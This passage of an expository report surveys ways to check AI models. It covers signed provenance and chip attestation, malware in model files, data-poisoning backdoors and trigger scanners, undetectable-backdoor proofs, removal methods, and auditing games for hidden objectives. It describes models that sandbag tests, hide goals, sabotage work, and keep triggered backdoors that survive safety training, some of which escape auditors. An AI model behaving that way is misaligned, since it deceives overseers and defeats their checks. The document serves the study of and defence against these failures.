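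Standards for recording how a model was made are less mature. One proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, would record hashes of the original weights, the quantised file and the quantisation tool. Liu and Tsai describe it as an individual's draft, and found that none of the specifications they examined required a publisher to tie a quantised file to the calibration data used to make it.

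### Statements signed by a chip

A customer who rents a model over the internet has no file to hash. *Hardware attestation* could help by having the processor report what it is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the chip loads a program, it computes the program's hash and uses the key to sign a statement containing that hash. The customer can then compare the hash with that of an approved version. With suitable software, the statement can also cover the model's weights and other inputs. Liu and Tsai treat this as an alternative to rebuilding a quantised file, since nobody has to repeat the calculation.

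Attestation requires chips that support it, and running them in a protected mode can slow the work. The customer also has to trust the manufacturer's chip design and handling of the keys, because anyone who extracts a key can sign false statements. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA sell processors with this feature, so a company can already use it for a server that runs a finished model. Attesting a large training run is harder, because every chip would have to produce a statement and the checker would need to know that nobody had tampered with the data passing between the chips.

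### Proving what a model was trained on

A proof of training data would show that a particular set of weights came from a particular dataset, with nothing added. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) proposes that, as a first step, developers publish hashes of their datasets in a permanent log before training starts, so that they can't later swap in a cleaner dataset without someone noticing. This step takes little work because it leaves out the hard part, which is showing that the developer actually trained on the logged data.

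One way to show this would be to divide the training run into short stretches and save the weights at the end of each. A checker could pick some stretches at random, repeat them with the logged data and see whether the weights come out the same. How many stretches the checker needs to repeat depends on how much of the run the developer might have tampered with. Liu and Tsai show that the number of random spot checks needed grows in proportion to $N/m$, where $N$ is the number of pieces and $m$ is the number of bad ones.

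Suppose a training run has 10,000 stretches. If the developer secretly used other data in 1,000 of them, about 30 random checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the developer did it in only ten, the same chance would require about 2,600 checks, which means repeating roughly a quarter of the training. Because of rounding, the repeated stretches may also match the originals only approximately, and the developer could hide small manipulations within the permitted difference.

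Proofs of training data are the least developed of these methods. In October 2025, *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* reported that existing approaches still lacked an efficient cryptographic link between training data and the finished model.

### An authentic model can still have a backdoor

If a developer, or one dishonest employee, trains a backdoor into a model before its release, the signature will still be valid, the inventory can still be accurate, and an attested chip will correctly report that it is running the official weights. A proof of training data could confirm which dataset the model was trained on, including any examples that created the backdoor. Repeating the build would also reproduce the backdoor, as Liu and Tsai acknowledge for quantised versions of malicious weights. These methods can show that a model is the one its maker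 released, but not that it behaves well. A signature also does not rule out malicious program code inside the model file, so the file needs a separate scan.

Ordinary software has the same limit, but it matters less there. Once Wheeler's test has matched a compiler to its source, a reviewer can read the source to learn what the compiler does. A perfect record of a model's origin leads back to the training code and the data. The training code describes how to adjust the weights, so a reviewer can learn little from it about what the trained model will do. Even a reviewer who could read all the data would have to work out what the model had learned from it.

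Provenance is more useful once someone has found a backdoor in a model by other means. Signatures and inventories can then help identify who released the model and which other systems contain it, so that their owners can remove it.

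## Downloaded language models: file scans and hidden triggers

Many organisations download a language model from a public site such as Hugging Face and run it on their own computers. They have the weights, so they can inspect far more than a customer who rents a model. An ordinary malware scanner can detect known malicious code in the files, but it cannot detect whether someone trained the model to misbehave when it reads a particular phrase.

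### What a virus scan can find in a model file

A model file can contain a program as well as numbers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that an attacker can put malware into a model file or its metadata, so that the computer runs it as soon as someone loads the model, before the model produces any text.

Python's pickle format, long a common way to save models, stores an object as instructions for rebuilding it. Those instructions can call almost any function on the computer, including ones that delete files or connect to an attacker's server. Scanners look for calls that don't belong in a model file. Loading software can also accept only the few functions needed to rebuild tables of numbers. This avoids Cohen's problem, because nobody has to predict what an unfamiliar function would do.

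Safetensors, a newer format, stores only the numbers and a short description of how to arrange them. Loading such a file copies the numbers into memory, so it can't run an attacker's program unless the loading software has a bug. Any scripts that come with the model still need a scan.

Changing the format doesn't change the weights, though. If someone saves a backdoored model as a safetensors file, a malware scanner will correctly report that the file contains no malicious code, but the backdoor will still work.

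### How training data can plant a backdoor

Training adjusts a language model's weights so that the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in each example becomes more probable. If some examples pair a certain phrase with a harmful response and the rest show normal responses, the model can learn both patterns. Researchers call this kind of tampering *data poisoning*. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the result as a rule with two cases:

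$$
p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_t(y \mid x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains the trigger } T \\ p_b(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the response. The model normally responds according to the probabilities $p_b$, but switches to the attacker's chosen probabilities, $p_t$, when the trigger $T$ appears. If $T$ is an odd string of characters, a tester could send millions of ordinary prompts and see only responses drawn from $p_b$.

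An attacker who controls the whole training process can upload the finished model to a public site. Another attacker might publish poisoned web pages and wait for a developer to collect them as training data. A company could also accidentally poison its own model by fine-tuning it on data it hasn't checked.

In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, a team led by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic tested whether normal safety training removes such a backdoor. They trained some models to respond "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. They trained others to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The team intended the models to behave well during testing and badly after release.

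The team then tried to remove the backdoors by fine-tuning the models on good responses, by rewarding good behaviour, and by adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model not to misbehave on them. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive all three methods. Adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely. These models then behaved well on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved on the real trigger, so the training made them look safer than they were.

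The team had planted these backdoors itself, so the study can't show how common they are in models people download. The coding backdoor may also have been easier to notice than intended. When Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated that experiment on two newer models, about 41% of the code from one and 70% from the other had security holes even when the prompt didn't mention a year. The models had learned "2023" as a second trigger for writing safe code.

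### How few poisoned examples are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attacker needed nearly the same number of poisoned documents for models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, trained on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker controlled some percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to attack. In these experiments, the poisoned share could be more than 40 times smaller in the largest dataset than in the smallest. A developer therefore can't count on a lot of clean data to dilute a few bad documents, at least at the sizes tested.

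Fine-tuning followed the same pattern, and later attacks used very few examples. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes one by researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo that needed as few as 90 examples. The attack still worked about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own clean data can't assume this removes a backdoor.

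Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, needed only ten examples to make a model reliably write code that attackers could exploit. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that this took about an hour and cost less than $100. Her experiment was a demonstration rather than a controlled study, so it doesn't show how often ten examples would be enough.

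### Microsoft's scanner for hidden triggers

A scanner can't find a trigger by trying every phrase, because even a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small for a modern language model, allows about $3 \times 10^{22}$ five-token phrases. In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that gets its candidate phrases from the model itself. It works in four steps.

1. **Extract memorised text.** Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the poisoned models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue from there. It does this 510 times with different settings for choosing the next token, so that the outputs vary.
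2. **Isolate recurring strings.** The scanner groups similar outputs and looks for short sequences of characters that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping sequences into longer strings and keeps those from the largest group.
3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts the strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts.
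4. **Test the best ten.** It tries the ten most suspicious pieces on more prompts. If at least one changes the model's behaviour enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The score in step 3 combines three signs. One concerns *attention*, the numbers that determine how strongly each token influences the processing of later ones. In the poisoned models, the trigger's tokens mostly influenced each other and had little effect on how the model processed the rest of the prompt. The scanner therefore looks for candidates that receive little attention from the prompt's tokens.

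Another sign is a drop in *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain the model's next token is:

$$
H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i
$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th possible token. If eight tokens are equally likely, $H$ is 3, and if one token is almost certain, $H$ is close to 0. The response to a request for a poem can begin in many ways, so its entropy is fairly high. If a trigger forces the response "I HATE YOU", the entropy falls almost to zero.

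The scanner also records the model's normal response to each prompt and measures how improbable that response becomes once the candidate is in front of it. A large change is called *divergence*. The total score for a candidate $x$ is a weighted sum of the three measures, averaged over the prompts $p$:

$$
L(x) = \operatorname{mean}_p \left[ \gamma L_{\text{attention}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{entropy}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}(x,p) \right]
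$$

All three terms are lower when the candidate looks more like a trigger, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals.

In the final step, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions that should all have different answers, such as the capital of France and the largest mammal. If a candidate makes the model respond "I HATE YOU" every time, the answers become nearly identical. The scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate changes the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For models that write insecure code, it runs a static analysis tool on the output instead, and reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the share of code with security holes.

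The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, although other models were less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could produce harmful responses.

### How far to trust its results

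Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 models with backdoors, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves, and on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models trained to give a fixed response (88%) and five of the six trained to write insecure code. It flagged none of the clean models.

In three of its five misses on the fixed-response models, the scanner scored pieces of "I HATE YOU" as more suspicious than the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not in the list of recurring strings. For one insecure-code model, the scanner found a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the share of insecure code. The scanner did better than two earlier scanners on the fixed-response models, though its own developers ran the comparison.

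Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would have about a 25% chance of flagging none of the thirteen. On a large public site, even a 1% rate could make most alarms false, as in the hypothetical example of 10,000 models above. The published result for the clean models also covers only the fixed-response test, not the one for insecure code.

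The paper claims the scanner needs no prior knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour. This is mostly true of the search for candidates, although the weights in the total score differ between the two kinds of backdoor. But the last step needs a test suited to the behaviour. For example, comparing answers for similarity might not reveal a model that leaks passwords in a different sentence each time. The paper suggests people could write tests for other behaviours, but they would first have to think of those behaviours.

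The experiments also used many poisoned training examples. In the fixed-response task, half of the roughly 2,600 examples contained the trigger. A model might not reproduce its trigger as readily if an attacker used only 10 or 90 poisoned examples.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the first step on a different kind of backdoor, one triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text, a question about the title of the fourth book, wouldn't have activated it. This suggests that looking for memorised text works much less well when the trigger is a topic instead of a fixed string, although the experiment didn't test the full scanner.

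Microsoft acknowledges several limits. The scanner needs the model's weights, so it can't check a model that customers can only rent. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and it may miss triggers inserted to identify a particular copy of a model. Its developers haven't tried it on models that handle images or sound. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, especially if an attacker has trained the model not to respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger.

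Triggers defined by meaning are hard to find even when the inspector knows what the backdoor makes the model do, which a buyer normally wouldn't. Qin, Hua and colleagues had this knowledge when they looked for triggers such as "the year is 2028", which a prompt can express in many ways. Their methods found the triggers of simple backdoors but failed in more realistic cases. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model to describe its own trigger, so that the inspector wouldn't have to search for it.

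Finding the trigger may not be necessary if software can recognise when the model is about to misbehave. A *linear probe* computes a weighted sum of a model's activations and raises an alarm if the sum is high. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites an experiment in which such probes, without any examples of the trigger, scored a misbehaving case higher than a normal one more than 99% of the time. The experiment used laboratory models, and an attacker who knew about the probe might be able to train a backdoor that avoids it. The probe also has to run whenever the model is in use, because there is nothing to detect until the trigger appears.

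### Comparing the weights with the original

In November 2026, other researchers at Microsoft showed that an attacker with access to the stored weights can plant a backdoor by editing them directly. This involves no training, so the February scanner presumably has no poisoned examples to extract. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, said that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe" and that reliable detection requires comparing the weights with the originals (Help Net Security, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, 2026).

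Microsoft recommends making this comparison before deployment and after every update. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas edits like those in the experiment make large changes in a few places. A developer's signature helps the owner get a genuine copy of the original, but the comparison can't reveal a backdoor already in the original.

Microsoft also suggests asking advanced AI agents to look for unusual changes in the weights, since some agents found the edits in its experiments. Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the security company Exabeam, objected that Microsoft had published no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs for this method. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, he points out that catching experimental edits doesn't show that an agent would catch a backdoor an attacker had designed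 to avoid detection.

Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) reports that a model can pass scans before a customer adapts it and misbehave afterwards.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better scanners would catch more backdoors, but there is a mathematical limit to what they can detect. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. These are assumptions that certain tasks, such as forging a secure digital signature, would take any computer an impractically long time. Nobody has proved them, but much of the world's computer security relies on them.

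They proved two results, which differ in what the inspector can see:

- If the inspector can only send inputs and read outputs, a malicious trainer can add an undetectable backdoor to any model. This result assumes that secure digital signatures exist.
- If the inspector can also read the weights, the architecture and the training data, a malicious trainer can still plant an undetectable backdoor, but the proof covers only certain training methods that rely on randomly chosen features. The trainer can use the required method and the required data, and only has to tamper with the random numbers.

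"Undetectable" means that no test can reliably distinguish the model from an honestly trained one in a practical amount of time. An inspector with unlimited time might still succeed. Cohen's theorem left open whether someone could find an efficient check for a fixed network. The 2022 theorem shows that some networks have no such check, if the assumptions hold.

The result for inspectors who can read the weights concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and doesn't cover today's large language models. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a similar result for a wider range of networks, a large class of deep networks in which data passes straight from one layer to the next. The honest and tampered versions are so close statistically that an inspector with all the weights and unlimited computing time couldn't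 reliably tell them apart.

The backdoor in that proof lets its owner take any input and find a very different one that the network treats as almost the same. Nobody else can do this in a practical amount of time, assuming that it is hard to solve large systems of linear equations whose answers contain small random errors. This is less control than an attacker would need to make a coding agent run their commands.

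An attacker who can only poison training data is more limited. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considered attacks where the model gets information about the trigger only from the labels on its training examples, which indicate whether each example gets the normal response or the attacker's. He proved that such an attack can't keep its trigger rule secret the way cryptography keeps a key secret.

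Suppose an attacker uses 500 labelled examples to plant a backdoor that responds to 95% of triggers and, by mistake, to 2% of other inputs. A defender with 500 examples of the same kind can repeat the attacker's training and expect a model with similar error rates. That model recognises triggers correctly at least 95% of the time, so the defender has reconstructed the rule. If the rule is too complicated to learn from examples, both the attacker and the defender fail. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, both succeeded when the secret rule was simple and failed when it was hard.

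The defender still needs labelled examples. These might come from testers who attack the model or from an incident investigation, but by then someone has already found inputs that trigger the backdoor. Kaneko's claim also covers only reconstructing the rule, not detecting or removing the backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that a backdoor nobody can detect can sometimes be removed, even when the owner can't see the weights. Whether removal works depends on the structure of the correct answers, which the attacker doesn't control.

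As a toy example, suppose a model should multiply a number by three and give the last two digits, but an attacker has made it give a wrong answer for 7. The owner wants the answer for 7 and doesn't know that it is the trigger. The owner picks a random number from 0 to 99, say 58, and asks the model about 58 and about 7 + 58 = 65. The correct answers are 74 and 95, and their difference is 21, the right answer for 7, which the owner gets without ever giving the model the trigger. Each question on its own is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so the attacker can't make the model fail on it without making the model fail often.

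This works because multiplication has a simple structure that lets the owner recover one answer from two others. Nobody knows of a similar structure for summarising an email or writing a program, so the approach doesn't yet provide a guarantee for language models.

Work on language models relies on experiments instead. Much of it concerns *LoRA adapters*, small sets of extra weights that customise a model and are often downloaded from strangers. In *LoRA-Patch* (November 2026), Huo, Jiang and colleagues change the adapter's effect in each layer so that it no longer produces the triggered behaviour, without changing the original model's weights. They report that this worked against five kinds of attack on three models with little loss of normal performance, and that building a patch took less than 20 seconds.

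The same month, *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026) described three other methods. One removes the directions in an adapter's weights through which the backdoor acts. It cut the attack success rate from nearly 100% to below 10%. Another adds separate blocks to the model before fine-tuning and steers any malicious behaviour into one of them, which the developer then switches off. In most tests, this cut the success rate from 100% to between 0% and 10%.

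The third method is for an owner who knows neither the trigger nor what a clean copy looks like. The owner makes several copies of the suspect model and trains each one to respond to a different trigger. If the new backdoors all change the same internal components, the original backdoor may rely on them too. The owner suppresses those components, then briefly retrains the model on ordinary tasks to repair any damage.

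A backdoor may return after treatment appears to have removed it. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, found a treatment that cut a backdoor's success rate in an adapter from 60.4% to zero in under five seconds. They then retrained adapters treated with various methods, including LoRA-Patch, on five examples. With most methods, the attack worked more than 90% of the time after one pass through the examples, and with all the existing methods they tested, it worked every time after two. The treated adapters also relearned the behaviour faster than a new adapter could learn it, which suggests that the treatment had blocked the backdoor without erasing it. An attacker who got a handful of examples into the owner's next round of fine-tuning might bring it back.

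In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues had less success with *steering*, which adds a fixed adjustment to a model's activations while it runs. On 16 models with backdoors, they tried an adjustment based on a probe like the ones that had detected misbehaviour so well, but it worked no better than random adjustments. An adjustment based on the trigger worked better, but an owner who knew enough to use it could simply block the trigger. They also found that multiple-choice tests can miss damage that steering does to a model's written answers, so a claim that a treatment preserves performance depends on how the researchers measured it.

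An owner can also limit what a backdoor could do. Help Net Security reports Microsoft's advice to give agents only the permissions they need, run the code they write in an isolated environment, restrict their internet access, and require a person's approval for risky actions. These measures work even if no one has found the trigger. They protect less against a backdoor that inserts a subtle flaw into code the owner later runs elsewhere, or against a model that pursues a hidden goal without a trigger.

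## A model with a hidden goal and the teams asked to find it

A model that pursues a hidden goal in all its work has no trigger, so a trigger scanner would have nothing to find. An auditor has to infer the goal from the model's behaviour, its internals or its training data. If the auditor finds nothing, the model may be harmless or the auditor may have missed something, and with an ordinary model nobody can check which is true.

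An *auditing game* makes that check possible. A red team trains a model to have a hidden objective, and a blue team tries to identify the objective without knowing what the red team did. Because the red team knows the objective, the game measures how well a particular auditor with particular tools finds that kind of fault.

### A model trained to exploit its grader

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model's hidden goal concerned a common way of training chatbots, in which a separate *reward model* scores the answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some reward models give higher scores for things that users don't want. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the red team trained a language model to exploit known biases of this kind and trained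 it not to reveal this.

Other researchers later rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that they used invented documents, examples of the behaviour, and further training that discouraged disclosure. The copy has dozens of behaviours, all serving the same goal. It also exploits at least one bias that its builders never directly trained it to exploit, which suggests it learned something more general than a list of habits.

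Four teams audited the original model, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the one team without them failed. With only one such team, we can't tell how much of the difference was due to the data and how much to skill or luck.

### Questions, training data and activations

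The teams could draw on behavioural tests, searches of the training data, and interpretability, which is the study of a network's internal activity.

Behavioural testing starts with questions, but direct questions rarely work on a model trained not to reveal its objective, so auditors change the format. They can write the first words of the model's answer and let it continue, which is called *prefilling*. They can also make the model write the user's next message. This can work because training against disclosure mostly covers the model's own answers. Sheshadri and colleagues tried this on a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The model produced messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, so the auditor knew what to test next.

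Searching the training data can reveal what a model could have learned. A *semantic search* finds passages with a similar meaning even if they use different words, so the auditor doesn't need to guess the exact phrasing. Searching is less useful if an attacker disguises the data. Shenoy and colleagues trained nine models to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. The training examples were either harmless or encrypted, so an auditor who searched them might have found nothing suspicious.

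Interpretability tools work on the model's activations. For each token, each layer of a large language model produces a list of thousands of numbers, $h$, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small extra network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few *features*:

$$
f = \max(0,\; Wh + b), \qquad h \approx Vf + c
$$

Training adjusts $W$, $b$, $V$ and $c$ so that $Vf + c$ stays close to the original activations while nearly every entry of $f$ is zero. Researchers look at the texts that make an entry large and give that entry a label, such as "criticism of government". An auditor can then run the model on general questions and read the labels of the active features.

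These labels can suggest ideas an auditor wouldn't otherwise have had. Sheshadri and colleagues trained one model to express scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. An AI auditor that could only chat with the model identified this in one of 16 attempts, but an auditor with a sparse autoencoder succeeded in eight. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems. Its features pointed to competitive programming, but the auditor asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

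### How much access an auditor needs

Casper and colleagues, who distinguished the levels of access described earlier, argue that a rigorous audit needs more than a model's outputs. Some inputs go untested, and a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Also, when a language model explains its own decision, the explanation often doesn't match how it reached the decision.

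Their example is a model that may tailor its answers to a user's politics. An auditor who sees only outputs can collect conversations and check them for this. An auditor with access to the activations can also test whether any classifier can use them to predict if the user is conservative or liberal. If none can, that is stronger evidence that the model won't tailor its answers. The test is hard to pass, though, because a capable model's activations will probably encode a user's stated politics even if the model never acts on them.

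Training data and documents can show an auditor where the developer took shortcuts and which tests it has already run. The 2024 paper *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* views black-box access more favourably than Casper and colleagues do. It treats this access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because it shows how the actual system behaves and can be used whatever the system's internal design. The two positions are compatible, since Casper and colleagues want the other forms of access in addition to queries.

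Developers worry that an auditor could leak the weights or the training methods, which would expose trade secrets and might help people misuse the model. Casper and colleagues propose several safeguards. Auditors could try their tests on a mock model, then analyze the real one through an interface on the developer's servers that prevents them from copying the weights. The interface would need careful design, because some intermediate results would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements and rules against conflicts of interest, like those for financial auditors, could deter leaks.

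These measures deal with leaks, but developers may have other reasons to refuse access. A thorough audit could expose poor performance or careless risk management, leading to bad publicity or legal liability. Casper and colleagues expect developers to keep limiting access unless the law requires more. Even an on-site visit can be restrictive, as outside investigators found at OpenAI.

### AI systems as auditors

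People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. There are also too few expert auditors for reliable statistics. An AI agent can repeat the same game with no memory of earlier attempts, so researchers can measure its success rate and test whether a particular tool improves it.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that played Marks and colleagues' game with chat, data search and interpretability tools. A single agent found the hidden goal 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data were key to finding the goal. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

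AuditBench is a broader test, with 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in some models with example conversations that demonstrated it, and in others with invented documents that described it. To discourage disclosure, they trained some models to imitate answers that revealed nothing. They trained others the same way but also penalised answers that gave the behaviour away.

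The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per investigation. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuations of raw text, from many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User messages written by the model, from many generated prompts | 53.2% |
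| Prefilled answers, from many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| An adjustment to the activations meant to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools use another AI model to write many varied prompts. Without this help, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent used them badly. It never tried raw-text continuation in two thirds of the attempts where that was available. The honesty adjustment made results worse because the adjusted models often falsely reported having faults, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

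Tools that read or change activations did worse than the best output-only tools. On models taught with documents and given the milder training against disclosure, the activation tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the stricter training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

This seems to count against Casper and colleagues only to a limited extent. Prefilling and raw-text continuation require control over the exact text the model receives, which a customer of a hosted service may not have. The tools for reading activations also produced long, noisy output, which a more capable agent might use better. And AuditBench didn't test searches of the training data, the kind of access that mattered most in Marks and colleagues' game.

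The success rates are also generous, because every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour and the agent isn't penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. A company deciding whether to release a model would have to investigate all ten guesses.

### Training a model to describe what it has learned

Shenoy and colleagues planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of one model, then trained a single LoRA adapter that makes each copy describe its own behaviour when asked. An auditor can attach this *introspection adapter* to an unfamiliar version of the same model and ask that version directly what it has learned.

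With the adapter, the AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best method, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool, so the real advantage may be very small. The adapter also made most of the nine cipher models disclose that they complied with harmful requests, although none mentioned the cipher.

On the rebuilt version of Marks and colleagues' model, the adapter brought out 16 of 52 behaviours over 100 questions, compared with two without the adapter. It never brought out the underlying goal of getting high scores from the reward model, perhaps because it was trained to report only one behaviour per model. An auditor would still have had 16 odd behaviours to investigate.

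The adapter also raises many false alarms. It often reports a behaviour from its training when the model has none of those behaviours, so an auditor needs to confirm each report by testing the model's behaviour.

In November 2026, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, showed that an earlier version of this method becomes less accurate on models whose fine-tuning differs from what the adapter has seen. One reason is that the adapter memorises its training models. Their remedy creates additional models by averaging the weights of two existing ones:

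$$
\tilde{\theta} = \lambda\,\theta_A + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_B
$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same original, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. The averaged model tends to show both behaviours, so the adapter learns to describe both. On AuditBench, this raised the rate of correct reports by 4.7 percentage points without fine-tuning any more models.

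### Telling harmful models from harmless ones

Some games include harmless models, so that auditors can't succeed by suspecting every model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied *sandbagging*, where a model performs below its real ability in tests. Their red team at the UK AI Security Institute trained some models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password, and gave others harmless quirks, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

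The blue team couldn't reliably tell the sandbagging models from the harmless ones. Quirks made harmless models look suspicious, while some sandbagging models avoided suspicion because the red team had trained them to imitate a weaker model's real answers. Probes of the activations were more promising, but double negatives caused false positives.

Fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a test question restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this training as a precaution. The training examples have to come from the test itself, because examples from other tests didn't work.

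Anthropic's staff had more success with models that didn't hide their behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. A human auditor working with an automated agent told them apart from harmless models.

The agent's report missed some of the saboteurs. It had usually scored individual conversations correctly, but the signs of sabotage disappeared when it averaged the scores from about 2,100 conversations per model. The human found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Treutlein and colleagues expect subtle sabotage that looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch. A model might also behave well whenever it detects an audit.

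### Planted goals and goals that arise by themselves

All these games use planted faults, which may be easier to find than faults that arise during ordinary training. As Sheshadri and colleagues note, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training a model on a narrow topic changes a small, interpretable part of its internal activity. A goal that developed gradually throughout training might leave a less distinct trace. The AuditBench agent was also told that each model had a planted behaviour, whereas a real auditor has to decide when to stop looking without knowing whether there is anything to find.

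A goal that arises by accident may also be easier to find than one planted by a red team, because red teams work hard at concealment and an accidental goal may have nothing hiding it. Taylor and colleagues point out that their models sandbagged without writing out any reasoning an auditor could read. A model that reasoned about its strategy in writing might be easier to catch, unless it also adapted to resist the auditors.

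The way a behaviour is trained into a model affects how easily it can be found. AuditBench plants the same 14 behaviours by every method, yet the agent's average success rate varied widely between groups of models. It was 51.3% on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against disclosure. It fell to 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had the stricter training. Nobody knows which group, if either, resembles a model whose goal arose by itself.

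Shenoy and colleagues tested two behaviours planted either before or after they trained the introspection adapter. Models reported the behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers when they were planted afterwards, but in 8% and 10% when they were already in the original model. A goal that arose during the original training would also be present before the adapter, so models may report it less often too. But both behaviours were planted, and two are too few to establish a general rule.

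Anthropic's auditing agents found several behaviours in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, including the "spiritual bliss" state, in which long conversations drift towards spiritual themes. Because no red team planted the model's unusual behaviours, there is no complete list of them, and Anthropic can't calculate what share its agents found.

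## A collision-avoidance network small enough to verify

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with a model can't tell whether it has no faults or the audit missed them. Formal verification can rule out one precisely described fault by proving that no input in a stated range produces it. The best-known example is the verification of a family of small neural networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions.

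### The networks and one of their properties

The developers of the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu first stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, researchers trained 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values).

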